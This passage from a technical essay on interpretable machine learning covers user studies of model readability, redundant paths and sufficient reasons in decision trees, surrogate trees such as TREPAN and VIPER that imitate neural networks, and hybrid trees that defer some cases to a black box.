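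Being able to follow a model doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The models were linear, so each predicted price was a weighted sum of features. Some people saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight, and the weights were visible to some and hidden from others. The predictions were the same in every case.

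People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its advice more closely than other people did. For unusual apartments where the model was badly wrong, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct it. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them and distracted them from the apartments' odd features.

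The result might not carry over fully to trees. A linear model shows all its weights at once, but a tree can show just one path, and an error might be easier to spot when that path ends after an irrelevant question. The participants were also members of the public pricing apartments, whereas Shapiro, who found and corrected errors by reading explanations, had studied the endgame for months and knew which positions were wrong. A readable model may help mainly when someone knows the subject and is looking for a particular fault. That would still make it valuable for an audit, but it would do little to help a busy clerk catch errors during ordinary work.

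Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared readable models with black boxes in two public policy settings. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well people thought they understood the model. The black boxes did about as well as the readable models. One reason the researchers suggest is, again, that more information about a model can confuse people.

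These tests cover only part of what a reader might want. Someone who knows nothing about a model can often guess that it will predict failure for a student with poor grades. A refused applicant can learn which conditions decided her case from a short path, but not from knowing the most important feature. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that people will understand a model better just because it belongs to a readable type.

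### What a computer can check in an unreadable tree

A defender of large trees could reply that nobody needs to keep the whole tree in mind. A computer can search a tree with 50,000 leaves for every path that includes an applicant's address, or for the leaves that affect the most people. An auditor can then read ten paths instead of 50,000.

A computer can also prove general claims about a tree. Suppose a bank says that a higher income, with nothing else changed, never turns an approval into a refusal. The check works like this:

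1. List the range of values of each feature that leads to each leaf.
2. Take every pair of one approval leaf and one refusal leaf.
3. Check whether an applicant could move from the first leaf to the second by earning more, with all other features the same.

If no pair allows this, the bank's claim is true for every possible applicant. A tree with 50,000 leaves has at most 25,000 × 25,000 = 625 million such pairs, which a computer can check.

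The same method quickly becomes impractical for a forest. An applicant reaches one leaf in each tree, so a forest of 500 trees with 64 leaves each has up to 64<sup>500</sup>, or about 10<sup>903</sup>, combinations of leaves. Most of these are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, and a clever program can rule out many at once, but it may still fail to finish. A single large tree therefore has an advantage over a forest even when it is too large for people to read.

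This is a good reason to prefer a tree in a system that has to meet fixed safety or fairness rules. But somebody has to think of each claim before a computer can check it. The bank's tree could pass the test on income and still use address as a stand-in for race. A person reading a small tree may notice a strange split they wouldn't have thought to search for. The proof also covers only what the tree predicts, not whether the applicants it rejects would have failed to repay.

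Chess allows a stronger check because the database contained the result of every position. Shapiro used it to find the 15 positions his rules got wrong, but he still needed the printed explanations to find out why. The database also had a mistake, made when its builders marked the positions that were already decided. They counted one position as a win for White because they assumed that White could always avoid stalemate by promoting the pawn to a rook instead of a queen. In that position, promoting to a rook also causes stalemate, and a bishop or knight is too weak to win. The researchers found the mistake by comparing the database with the rules they had developed from the experts' examples.

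## Paths that cite irrelevant facts

A computer can also check whether each question on a path affects the prediction at its end. In the clinic's tree, one path predicts attendance for patients who have missed an appointment before and booked no more than two weeks ahead. If the clinic gives a patient this path as its reason, it implies that she is predicted to attend partly because she missed an earlier appointment. But the missed appointment makes no difference, because the tree predicts attendance for everyone who books no more than two weeks ahead.

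Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found redundant paths like this one in most of the trees they examined, including trees from textbooks. They conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means having short explanations.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that settles the model's prediction, with none to spare. Let *f*(*x*) be the prediction for a case *x*, and let *v* be the case we want to explain. A set *S* of features is a sufficient reason for *f*(*v*) if:

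1. every possible case *x* that has the same values as *v* for the features in *S* also has *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*), and
2. condition 1 fails if we remove any feature from *S*.

Other researchers call the same thing a prime implicant explanation or an abductive explanation (Marques-Silva, 2023, *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*).

In Varian's four-leaf Titanic tree, a 40-year-old first-class passenger reaches a leaf that predicts survival because she was not in third class, not under 16 and not in second class. First-class passengers under 16 reach a different leaf that also predicts survival, so her class alone determines the prediction and the age test on her path is redundant.

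We can test each path by letting one feature vary while holding the other fixed:

| Path | Prediction | If class can vary | If age can vary | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third class | Dies | Changes in first class | Not on the path | Class |
| First or second class, under 16 | Survives | Changes in third class | Changes for second-class adults | Class and age |
| Second class, 16 or over | Dies | Changes in first class | Changes for second-class children | Class and age |
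| First class, 16 or over | Survives | Changes in second class | Never changes | Class |

Only the last path is redundant, but 276 of the 1,046 passengers follow it.

The path for children needs both features because it covers both first and second class. For a 10-year-old girl in first class, however, her class alone is a sufficient reason, since the tree predicts survival for everyone in first class. Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish reasons for a path, which use the conditions along it, from reasons for a single case, which use that case's exact values. They count a path as redundant only if one of its features is unnecessary for everyone who follows the path.

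In this tree, the redundancy comes from the order of the questions. Another tree with four leaves makes the same predictions:

- Was the passenger in first class?
  - Yes: predict survival
  - No: was the passenger in third class?
    - Yes: predict death
    - No: was the passenger under 16?
      - Yes: predict survival
      - No: predict death

This tree has no redundant paths, but an algorithm like GOSDT would give both trees the same score and so would not favor this one.

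### Why reordering doesn't always help

The clinic's tree has a redundant path whichever question comes first, as does any three-leaf tree that uses two yes-or-no features to predict one of two outcomes. One answer to the first question leads straight to a leaf that predicts, say, outcome A. The other answer leads to a second question, whose two leaves must predict A and B, because otherwise the question wouldn't change the prediction. Anyone who reaches A through the second question would also have got A by answering the first one differently, so the first question is redundant for them.

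With more features, the redundancy can grow without limit. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant who has at least one of *m* warning signs:

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*m*</sub>) = *x*<sub>1</sub> or *x*<sub>2</sub> or … or *x*<sub>*m*</sub>

Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that computes this function correctly has a path with *m* features where a single one would be enough. The proof follows the tree down from the top:

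1. Whichever warning sign the tree tests first, a "yes" means refusal, so that branch ends in a leaf.
2. A "no" leaves the same problem with *m* − 1 signs, so the next question works in the same way.
3. The tree is therefore a chain, and an applicant who has only the last sign has to answer all *m* questions.
4. That last sign is a sufficient reason for refusing her, so the other *m* − 1 questions on her path are redundant.

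*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an earlier proof in which the features come in pairs. The output is "yes" if a case has both features of at least one pair. A path in the tree can then test every feature, even though the last pair is enough for a "yes".

The theorem applies to the chess trees that Shapiro found readable. His chain of questions about delays tests for at least one kind of delay, just as the bank checks for at least one warning sign. In 30 positions the only delay is a hidden check, but the path first rules out four other delays. A chess player would say only that there is a hidden check. So a tree can be easy to follow and still have many redundant paths.

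A very long redundant path may also be rare. If there are ten warning signs and every combination is equally common, only one applicant in 1,024 follows the longest path to a refusal. Nearly half of all applicants follow a redundant path, but the average is only about one redundant question per applicant.

### How common redundant paths are

In 2020, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. ITI (Incremental Tree Induction) grows and prunes trees in the conventional way. IAI, from the company Interpretable AI, searches for optimal trees, and the researchers limited its trees to a depth of six. On average, 46.9% of ITI's paths and 32.1% of IAI's were redundant, but the share varied widely:

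| Dataset | Paths in IAI's tree | Redundant | Paths in ITI's tree | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes | 42 | 33% | 255 | 75% |
| Car ratings | 22 | 86% | 29 | 65% |
| Spam | 32 | 37% | 72 | 76% |
| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | 469 | 25% |
| Letters | 64 | 1% | 2,429 | 6% |

The trees for digits and letters probably do better because they have more possible outcomes, ten for digits and 26 for letters. A different answer is then more likely to lead to a different prediction, so fewer questions are redundant. The 2020 paper is the right source for the ITI figures, because the 2022 paper repeats IAI's figures under ITI's name.

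The redundant paths in IAI's small trees usually had only one or two unnecessary features. On average, unnecessary features made up 25% of the features on these paths for adult incomes and 45% for car ratings.

Izza and colleagues also report that redundant paths cover 98% of cases in ITI's tree for spam. But they count every possible combination of feature values equally, even if no email has ever had it. In the clinic's tree, the redundant path covers one in four combinations but only 15 of the 100 patients.

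Some of the largest figures, for deep trees, may also partly reflect repeated tests of the same feature. The 2022 paper compares the number of tests on a path with the number of features in a sufficient reason. In a tree for adult incomes, one path has 16 tests and its sufficient reasons have eight features each. The dataset has only 12 features, so at least four of the tests must use a feature already tested on that path. Combining "over 30" and "over 40" into one condition shortens a path without showing that age was irrelevant.

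Izza and colleagues then list 24 published trees from textbooks, surveys and other papers, each with at least one redundant path. Two of the four paths are redundant in the first tree in Breiman's book on CART, as are two of seven in one of Quinlan's trees and 13 of 20 in a tree from a medical application. The list isn't exhaustive, and eight of its trees have only three leaves, which makes a redundant path hard to avoid. Still, it includes several larger trees that their authors chose as good examples.

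Searching for an optimal tree doesn't prevent the problem either. The best four-leaf tree for Dawson's Titanic data predicts survival for women and children outside third class. A second-class boy's path includes the fact that he is male, which can't be a reason for predicting that he survives. For men outside third class, the question about third class is redundant, because the tree predicts death for every man. These two paths cover 1,221 of the 2,201 people.

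Izza and colleagues reprint a tree for the rearrest data that OSDT, a forerunner of GOSDT, produced:

- Does the defendant have more than three prior offences?
  - Yes: predict rearrest
  - No: is the defendant 26 or older?
    - Yes: predict no rearrest
    - No: does the defendant have any juvenile crimes on record?
      - Yes: predict rearrest
      - No: does the defendant have two or three prior offences?
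        - Yes: predict rearrest
        - No: predict no rearrest

Three of the five paths are redundant. For example, the tree predicts rearrest for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. If the court gave him the path as its explanation, he might think his clean juvenile record had counted against him, but the tree would predict rearrest with or without it.

### Removing the redundant questions

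To find a sufficient reason, an algorithm can try to drop each feature on the path in turn:

1. Start with all the features on the path.
2. Let one feature take any value, and keep the path's conditions on the features that remain.
3. Follow every branch of the tree that is now possible. If any of them leads to a different prediction, put the feature back. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat this for the next feature until none is left to try.

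For the 20-year-old, if the algorithm drops prior offences, the remaining conditions also cover a defendant with none, for whom the tree predicts no rearrest, so the algorithm puts that feature back. It also keeps age, because without it the conditions would cover a 40-year-old with two prior offences, for whom the tree also predicts no rearrest. It leaves out juvenile crimes because dropping them doesn't change the prediction. The sufficient reason is that he is under 26 and has two or three prior offences.

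One pass through the features is enough. If dropping a feature can change the prediction, it still can after the algorithm has dropped others, because dropping more features only allows more cases.

The work of removing redundancy from a path grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of features on the path. For a tree with 50,000 leaves and a path with 20 features, the algorithm makes at most about two million node visits. In the 2020 experiments, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for IAI and 0.29 seconds for ITI on an ordinary laptop.

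Removing any feature from the result would make it insufficient, but another sufficient reason may have fewer features. In one deep tree for insurance data, a path with ten tests has 39 sufficient reasons, each with two to four features. The order in which the algorithm tries to drop features determines which one it finds.

Finding the smallest reason is NP-hard, a result that Izza and colleagues credit to Barceló and colleagues (2020). All known methods for finding it can take exponential time in the worst case. But a path with ten features has only 1,024 subsets of features, which a computer can check almost instantly. The difficulty matters for paths with dozens of features, which few people would want to read.

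The choice between reasons may cause more trouble in practice. A feature missing from one reason can be essential to another, so we can't always call a fact simply irrelevant. A bank could try dropping the applicant's address first, then give her a reason that doesn't mention it, even if most of the other reasons do. An auditor should therefore ask for all the reasons, or at least for a fixed order in which features are dropped.

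### What would have to change

A refused applicant may care less about why the model refused her than about what would have got her approved. A contrastive explanation addresses the second question by giving a set of features that could change the prediction if only their values changed, where no smaller set within it could do the same.

For the clinic's tree, the two kinds of explanation are:

| Patient | Prediction | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
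|---|---|---|---|
| Missed before, booked early | Misses | Absence and booking together | Absence; booking |
| Missed before, booked late | Attends | Booking | Booking |
| Never missed, booked early | Attends | Absence | Absence |
| Never missed, booked late | Attends | Absence; booking | Absence and booking together |

Here "early" means more than two weeks ahead, and a semicolon separates alternatives. Explaining the prediction for the patient in the top row takes both facts, but changing either one would reverse the prediction. For the patient in the bottom row, either fact is enough to explain the prediction, so both would have to change to reverse it.

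Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could change the prediction while leaving the sufficient reason intact, which is impossible by definition.

An algorithm can easily list all the contrastive explanations for a tree. For each leaf with a different prediction, it records which of the case's values conflict with the path to that leaf. It then discards any set that contains a smaller one. Each leaf adds at most one explanation, whereas the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

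For the 20-year-old defendant, the contrastive explanations are age and prior offences. He can't change his prior offences, and he can only wait to turn 26. The patient who booked early could book a future appointment at shorter notice. The tree would then predict that she attends, but she might not actually be more likely to come.

### Does redundancy make trees uninterpretable?

The conclusion that trees aren't interpretable depends heavily on how interpretability is defined. Marques-Silva calls the interpretability of models such as trees a myth, but he explicitly equates interpretability with short explanations that contain nothing unnecessary. The clinic's tree is still simulatable in Lipton's sense, because a person can step through it in seconds, even with a redundant question in it.

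Removing redundant facts can still leave an explanation too long to read easily. In a tree learned from data on fatal road accidents, Izza and colleagues found a path with 42 tests whose sufficient reasons have 10 to 14 features. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) acknowledges that sufficient reasons can be too long for people to understand. One remedy it describes is to accept a shorter set of facts that makes the prediction highly probable instead of certain.

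A feature can also be irrelevant to the predicted outcome but still affect how likely that outcome is. Patients who booked late and have missed an appointment before miss 27% of their appointments, compared with 10% for patients who have never missed one. The clinic's tree predicts attendance for both groups, so the sufficient reason doesn't include an earlier absence, even though a manager deciding whom to remind would want to know about it.

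The definition can allow for this. In Marques-Silva's version for models that predict a number, a reason must keep the output within a chosen margin. Suppose Varian's tree gave each leaf's survival rate instead of a yes or no. The rate is 63% for first-class adults and 94% for the leaf with the children, so with a margin of 10 percentage points, the 40-year-old's age would no longer be redundant.

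Another objection is that the definition covers every combination of values, including some that never occur. Suppose a hospital uses a tree that checks sex and then, for women, pregnancy. It assigns a low dose to pregnant women and a standard dose to everyone else. Formally, the sufficient reason for a low dose includes both sex and pregnancy, because the tree would assign a standard dose to a pregnant man. Most people would say pregnancy alone is enough. Marques-Silva recognises this criticism and points to methods that learn from data which combinations are realistic and ignore the rest.

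Despite this objection, the redundant paths are still redundant. If a question makes no difference across all cases, including impossible ones, it makes none across the realistic ones. Leaving out the impossible cases can only reveal more redundancy, as it does in the hospital's tree.

The best defence of the path is that it accurately records how the tree reached its prediction. The Titanic tree did use the 40-year-old's age, and an auditor would need to know that if a law prohibited using age. But it is a mistake to assume that every fact on the path made a difference to the prediction.

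Izza and colleagues also conclude, in trees' favour, that a computer can explain a tree's predictions quickly. For a random forest, finding even one sufficient reason is computationally hard, although Marques-Silva notes that modern solvers often manage it. Redundancy therefore seems a better argument for changing what programs print than for giving up trees. The clinic could show each patient her full path and grey out the answers that made no difference.

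## Trees fitted to a neural network

A path through a tree shows how that tree reached its prediction, though it may include irrelevant facts. If the tree is a surrogate for a neural network, the path may not show how the network reached its own prediction, because the network may have reached the same prediction in another way or made a different one.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik described an early algorithm for building such trees, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). An ordinary tree learner runs short of cases as it works downwards, because every split divides the ones it has. TREPAN avoids this by inventing new cases and having the network label them. It works as follows:

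1. The network labels all the training cases, and its predictions replace the real outcomes.
2. The tree starts as a single leaf. At each step, TREPAN picks the leaf where a split could raise fidelity most, which is the one with the highest value of (share of cases that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity in the leaf).
3. It gathers at least 1,000 cases that meet all the conditions on the path to that leaf. If there are too few real ones, it invents the rest by drawing a value for each feature from the range seen in the training data.
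4. It finds the best split on one feature, then tries to improve it by adding conditions.
5. It leaves a branch alone once the network gives nearly every case there the same label, and it stops altogether at a size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

Suppose 60% of patients reach one leaf, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach a second leaf, where it matches 60% of the time. Multiplying the share of patients who reach each leaf by the rate at which the tree and network disagree there gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the first leaf and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the second, so TREPAN splits the second leaf first.

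The added conditions in step 4 produce "m-of-n" splits, which check whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. For example, one split might check whether a patient meets at least two of these conditions: she has missed an appointment before, she booked more than two weeks ahead, and she is under 25. An ordinary tree needs five splits and six leaves to do the same. Such splits are well suited to imitating a network because its units also add up evidence from several inputs.

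In step 3, TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate unrealistic cases, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. The tree may then use some of its few splits to copy the network's behavior on such cases.

Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on real cases held back from training. Quinlan's C4.5 learned from the real outcomes:

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN |
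|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, though the difference for promoters could be due to chance. The m-of-n splits don't seem to be the main reason, because another learner that used them without a network was less accurate than TREPAN on all four. The splits also make TREPAN's trees look smaller than they are. If each condition inside a split is counted separately, TREPAN's tree for heart disease has 20.8 conditions and C4.5's has 17.5. For protein coding, TREPAN's tree is still much smaller by this count, with 36 conditions compared with 155 for C4.5's.

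The promoter tree matches the real outcome more often (87.6% of cases) than it matches the network it is meant to imitate (85.7%). The two models disagree on 14.3% of cases, and since there are only two possible outcomes, exactly one of them is right each time. The network is 3 percentage points more accurate overall, so these disagreements consist of about 8.7% of all cases where the network is right and 5.6% where the tree is right. A surrogate can therefore predict outcomes well while describing the network rather poorly.

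### Soft trees

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a tree for images in which each split uses all the pixels, because a single pixel reveals little about the image. The split multiplies each pixel by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of going right instead of left. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Training adjusts all the splits and leaves together. The prediction comes from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

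They trained some trees on the real labels alone and others on a mixture of the real labels and a network's predictions:

| Dataset | Tree, real labels only | Tree, with the network's predictions | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not given |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several combined) |

The network's predictions help because they contain more information than a label. The network might give a sloppy 3 an 80% probability of being a 3 and 15% of being an 8, which shows that the two digits look alike. But the better tree for digits still makes about four times as many mistakes as the network, and for letters the gap hardly narrows.

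Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but their accuracies on digits bound it. Both models must be right on at least 96.76 + 99.21 − 100 = 96.0% of images, and they must disagree on at least 2.45%, so fidelity is between 96.0% and 97.6%.

The tree for digits is eight levels deep. Each image has 784 pixels, so a path involves 6,272 weights, too many to check one by one. Readers can instead view the weights of each split as a picture. One split near the bottom only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its picture highlights the two places where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open, which explains the split well. The letters data consist of numerical measurements that don't form a picture, so for these data the soft tree seems little easier to read than a small network.

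### Trees that play games

Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) took the same approach to policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation.

Copying a policy is harder than copying a classifier. If a tree learns only from games the network played, its first mistake can lead to a position the network never reached, which the tree's training data doesn't cover. An earlier method, DAgger, lets the tree play and records what the network would have done in each position. It then adds those positions to the training data and grows a new tree.

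Their algorithm, VIPER, also takes into account how much each choice matters:

Importance of a position = expected reward from the network's action − expected reward from the worst action

VIPER picks training positions in proportion to how much a wrong move there would affect the outcome, then grows a tree with CART. In the video game Pong, a wrong move has almost no effect when the ball is far away, but it loses the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. Bastani and colleagues show why this weighting matters with an artificial game. Choosing a policy by fidelity alone would favour one that copies the expert almost everywhere but scores nothing over one that often differs from the expert but scores nearly the maximum.

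VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth the size of DAgger's. They performed perfectly at Pong, a toy version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. For Pong, the tree received positions and speeds instead of screen pixels.

The researchers wanted small trees mainly so that a computer could check them. In toy Pong there is no opponent, and the player only has to keep the ball from getting past the paddle. To prove that the tree always succeeds, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. The researchers gave a solver the tree's rules and the equations for the ball's motion, and it found a starting position for which the claim fails. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. Proofs like this are much harder for the neural network itself.

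A tree that a computer can check may still be far too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a person can trace a single decision through one of VIPER's deep trees but could not simulate the whole tree. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are also not the best available for their size.

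### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

All these trees are approximations, but an exact tree always exists for a common kind of network. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to construct it, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof.

The construction works for units that are made of straight pieces. The usual one, ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the clinic's network takes the number of appointments a patient has missed, *m*, and the number of weeks ahead she booked, *w*. It has two hidden units:

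*a* = max(0, *m* + *w* − 3)

*b* = max(0, *w* − 4)

score = *a* − *b*

It predicts a missed appointment if the score is above 2. Each unit is either on or off, so we can turn each into a question:

- Is *m* + *w* more than 3?
  - No: is *w* more than 4?
    - No: score = 0
    - Yes: impossible, because *m* can't be negative
  - Yes: is *w* more than 4?
    - No: score = *m* + *w* − 3
    - Yes: score = *m* + 1

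For a patient who has missed two appointments and booked six weeks ahead, the network computes *a* = 5, *b* = 2 and a score of 3. In the tree, the answer is yes twice, which gives 2 + 1 = 3. The tree gives the same score as the network for every patient, and it is fairly easy to read. For example, booking more than four weeks ahead has no further effect on the score.

The units in a second layer would take *a* and *b* as inputs. Each branch already has a formula for *a* and *b* in terms of *m* and *w*, so each new unit also becomes a question about *m* and *w*, though the question differs from branch to branch. Every hidden unit adds a level to the tree, so *d* units give up to 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already gives 2<sup>64</sup> branches.

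Many of these are impossible, like the one above. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer draws a straight line across the plane, and *n* lines divide a plane into at most 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 regions. There is a similar formula for more inputs:

| Units in one layer | Branches | Most that can be real, 2 inputs | Most that can be real, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 1,024 |
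| 64 | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2,081 | 184 billion |

Removing the impossible branches helps a lot with two inputs but not nearly enough with ten. Each leaf also holds a formula instead of a prediction, and each question combines all the inputs. Aytekin says the equivalence holds for any kind of unit, but concedes that the tree is infinitely wide for smoothly curved ones.

He hopes that it will help with the black-box problem, and for very small networks it does. He trained a small network to compute *y* = *x*² from values of *x* between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, but only five after he removes the branches that no input can reach. The boundaries between the leaves aren't symmetrical around zero, so the network had not learned that *x*² is the same for 2 and −2. For every *x* above 1, it uses the formula 3.47*x* − 2.83, which gives about 32 at *x* = 10 instead of 100.

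For larger networks, the equivalence mainly shows that being a tree doesn't make a model readable. A network is a very compact way of writing down an enormous tree. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that *M* units are enough to represent a tree with 2<sup>*M*</sup> leaves whose splits combine features.

Converting a small tree into a network is much easier than the reverse. In *Editable XAI* (2026), a user writes a tree and a program turns it into a network with the same structure. Where two answers must both be yes, the network uses a unit that adds them (1 for yes, 0 for no), subtracts 1 and outputs the result if it is positive. The same system has to approximate when it converts a network back into a readable tree.

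Some networks may compute a function that a small tree could also compute. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds such a tree in polynomial time by using the network's internal values. Methods that use only the network's outputs, such as TREPAN, have no comparably fast guarantee. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) also uses the network's internals, building a tree by tracing individual decisions through the network. The tree matches the network on the decisions used to build it, which is a weaker result than Aytekin's equivalence for every possible input.

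### Rudin's objection

People who want a readable tree for a large network therefore have to accept that it will sometimes disagree with the network. Rudin thinks this defeats the purpose, because someone given an explanation by a surrogate with 90% fidelity can't tell whether it is one of the 10% that are wrong. The average could also hide that the surrogate is wrong about every member of a minority that makes up a tenth of the cases.

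Her other objection applies even where the models agree. Suppose a black box never sees race and refuses every one of the invented lender's 200 applicants who has weak credit. A surrogate that refuses every black applicant and approves every white one matches it on the 80 black applicants with weak credit and the 80 white applicants with good credit, so its fidelity is 80%. Fidelity could easily be 95% if race and credit overlapped more, but the surrogate's explanation, "refused because she is black", would still be false every time.

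Rudin believes that something like this happened with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered after adjusting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. If the score falls with age along a curve, a straight line misses part of the effect, and some of that part can appear as an effect of race because race is correlated with age. This objection doesn't affect ProPublica's finding about unequal error rates, which doesn't depend on the linear model.

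### When an imitation may be good enough

One reply is to report fidelity for each leaf. A surrogate with two leaves and 90% fidelity overall might match the network on all 70 cases in one leaf but only 20 of the 30 in the other. A reader who knows this can rely on the first leaf. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) presents a program that displays these figures and lets the user collapse branches to trade fidelity for a smaller tree. On FICO's credit data, the surrogate for a neural network had a fidelity of 94.2% with 101 nodes, 97.7% with 203 and 100% with 325.

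The tree with 325 nodes could replace the network, but it isn't readable either. The 100% figure may be too high, because Di Castro and Bertini don't mention a separate set of test cases. Fidelity in each leaf addresses only the first objection, because a leaf reached by a split on race can match the black box perfectly even if the black box doesn't use race.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) responds to Rudin by measuring explanation methods in general, not trees specifically. It turns a black box's explanations into a predictor and compares that predictor with the black box. On the datasets tested, the gap was small, so the explanations left out little predictive information. The paper concedes that this doesn't settle the debate, because the gap doesn't measure whether someone can audit or contest a decision. For example, an explanation spread over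 forty features would score well but be useless in practice.

Another reply is to explain one case at a time. A simple model that imitates the network only for patients similar to this one has fewer ways to be wrong. For a ReLU network, the explanation can be exact. We run the network on her case, note which units are on, and write down the branch they define, without building the rest of the tree.

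But a correct local explanation can mislead. The patient who booked six weeks ahead is in the branch where the score is *m* + 1, and within that branch the number of weeks doesn't matter. But if she had booked three weeks ahead, her score would have been 2 and the network would have predicted that she would attend. A local explanation is only useful to her if it includes the boundaries of the region where it holds. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) complain in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that the popular local methods don't provide these boundaries, so users don't know where the approximation holds or how accurate it is there.

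Neither of Rudin's objections applies when the tree replaces the network, as VIPER's did, because the tree then makes the decisions itself. The concern is then how well the tree performs, and many trees perform worse than the network.

### Letting a tree decide only some cases

Schwartz and colleagues therefore let the tree decide only the cases it can decide well. Each leaf either gives a prediction or passes the case to a black box. When the tree decides, the path is the real reason for the prediction, and anyone else who follows the same path gets the same prediction. A surrogate can't guarantee this about the model it imitates.

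Their simplest method grows a tree with CART and then decides which leaves should defer. Deferring has a small cost per case, λ, and a leaf defers if

black box's mistakes + λ × cases in the leaf < tree's mistakes

The clinic could apply this to its three-leaf tree. With λ = 0.1 and invented figures for the black box:

| Leaf | Patients | Tree's mistakes | Black box's mistakes | Cost of deferring | Who decides |
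|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never missed | 60 | 6 | 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 | Tree |
| Missed, booked up to two weeks ahead | 15 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | Black box |
| Missed, booked more than two weeks ahead | 25 | 5 | 3 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | Tree |

The tree decides 85 of the 100 cases, and the combination makes 12 mistakes, compared with 15 for the tree alone and 9 for the black box. With λ = 0.05, the last leaf also defers, so the tree decides only 60 cases and the combination makes 10 mistakes.

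Schwartz and colleagues also tried two more complex methods, one that considers deferral while choosing each split and one that searches for the best tree. Neither was reliably better than the simple method. Across 15 datasets, all the methods' average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The simple method's average accuracy was 85.4% when the tree had to decide at least a quarter of the cases, 85.1% for half and 83.9% for three quarters. The comparison excludes three artificial problems on which greedy trees fail and the full search did better.

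They offer a partial explanation for the tie. If the black box is equally accurate everywhere and CART finds a tree with the lowest possible error rate *R*, a better choice of splits can reduce the error of the combination by at most *R*(1 − 2*R*). This bound is never more than 12.5 percentage points, and it is 8 points for a tree with a 10% error rate. It is larger than the differences they measured, and it no longer holds if the black box is much more accurate in some regions than in others. On artificial data where accuracy varied in this way, the more sophisticated methods did perform better.

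Their most ambitious test was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs. A neural network first recognised 112 features that people can understand, and a tree eight levels deep either used those features to name the species or passed the photograph to an image network. The tree decided 57% of the cases while matching the accuracy of a standard model that uses about 60,000 parameters for the same step. But the explanation depends on the features the first network recognised, so if that network wrongly detects a white breast, the tree's path will include the error.

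*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses several small trees in sequence. Each tree handles the cases it can and passes the rest to the next, and a black box handles whatever remains. After each stage, the algorithm trains a new black box and a new tree, giving the most weight to the cases still unhandled. It gives other cases less weight the further they are from that group, but keeps them in the training data because a black box trained only on a few hard cases would overfit.

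The following results allow at most 25% of cases to reach the black box, in this case XGBoost:

| Dataset | Single tree | Trees that can defer | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Spam | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| FICO loans | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| RL | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

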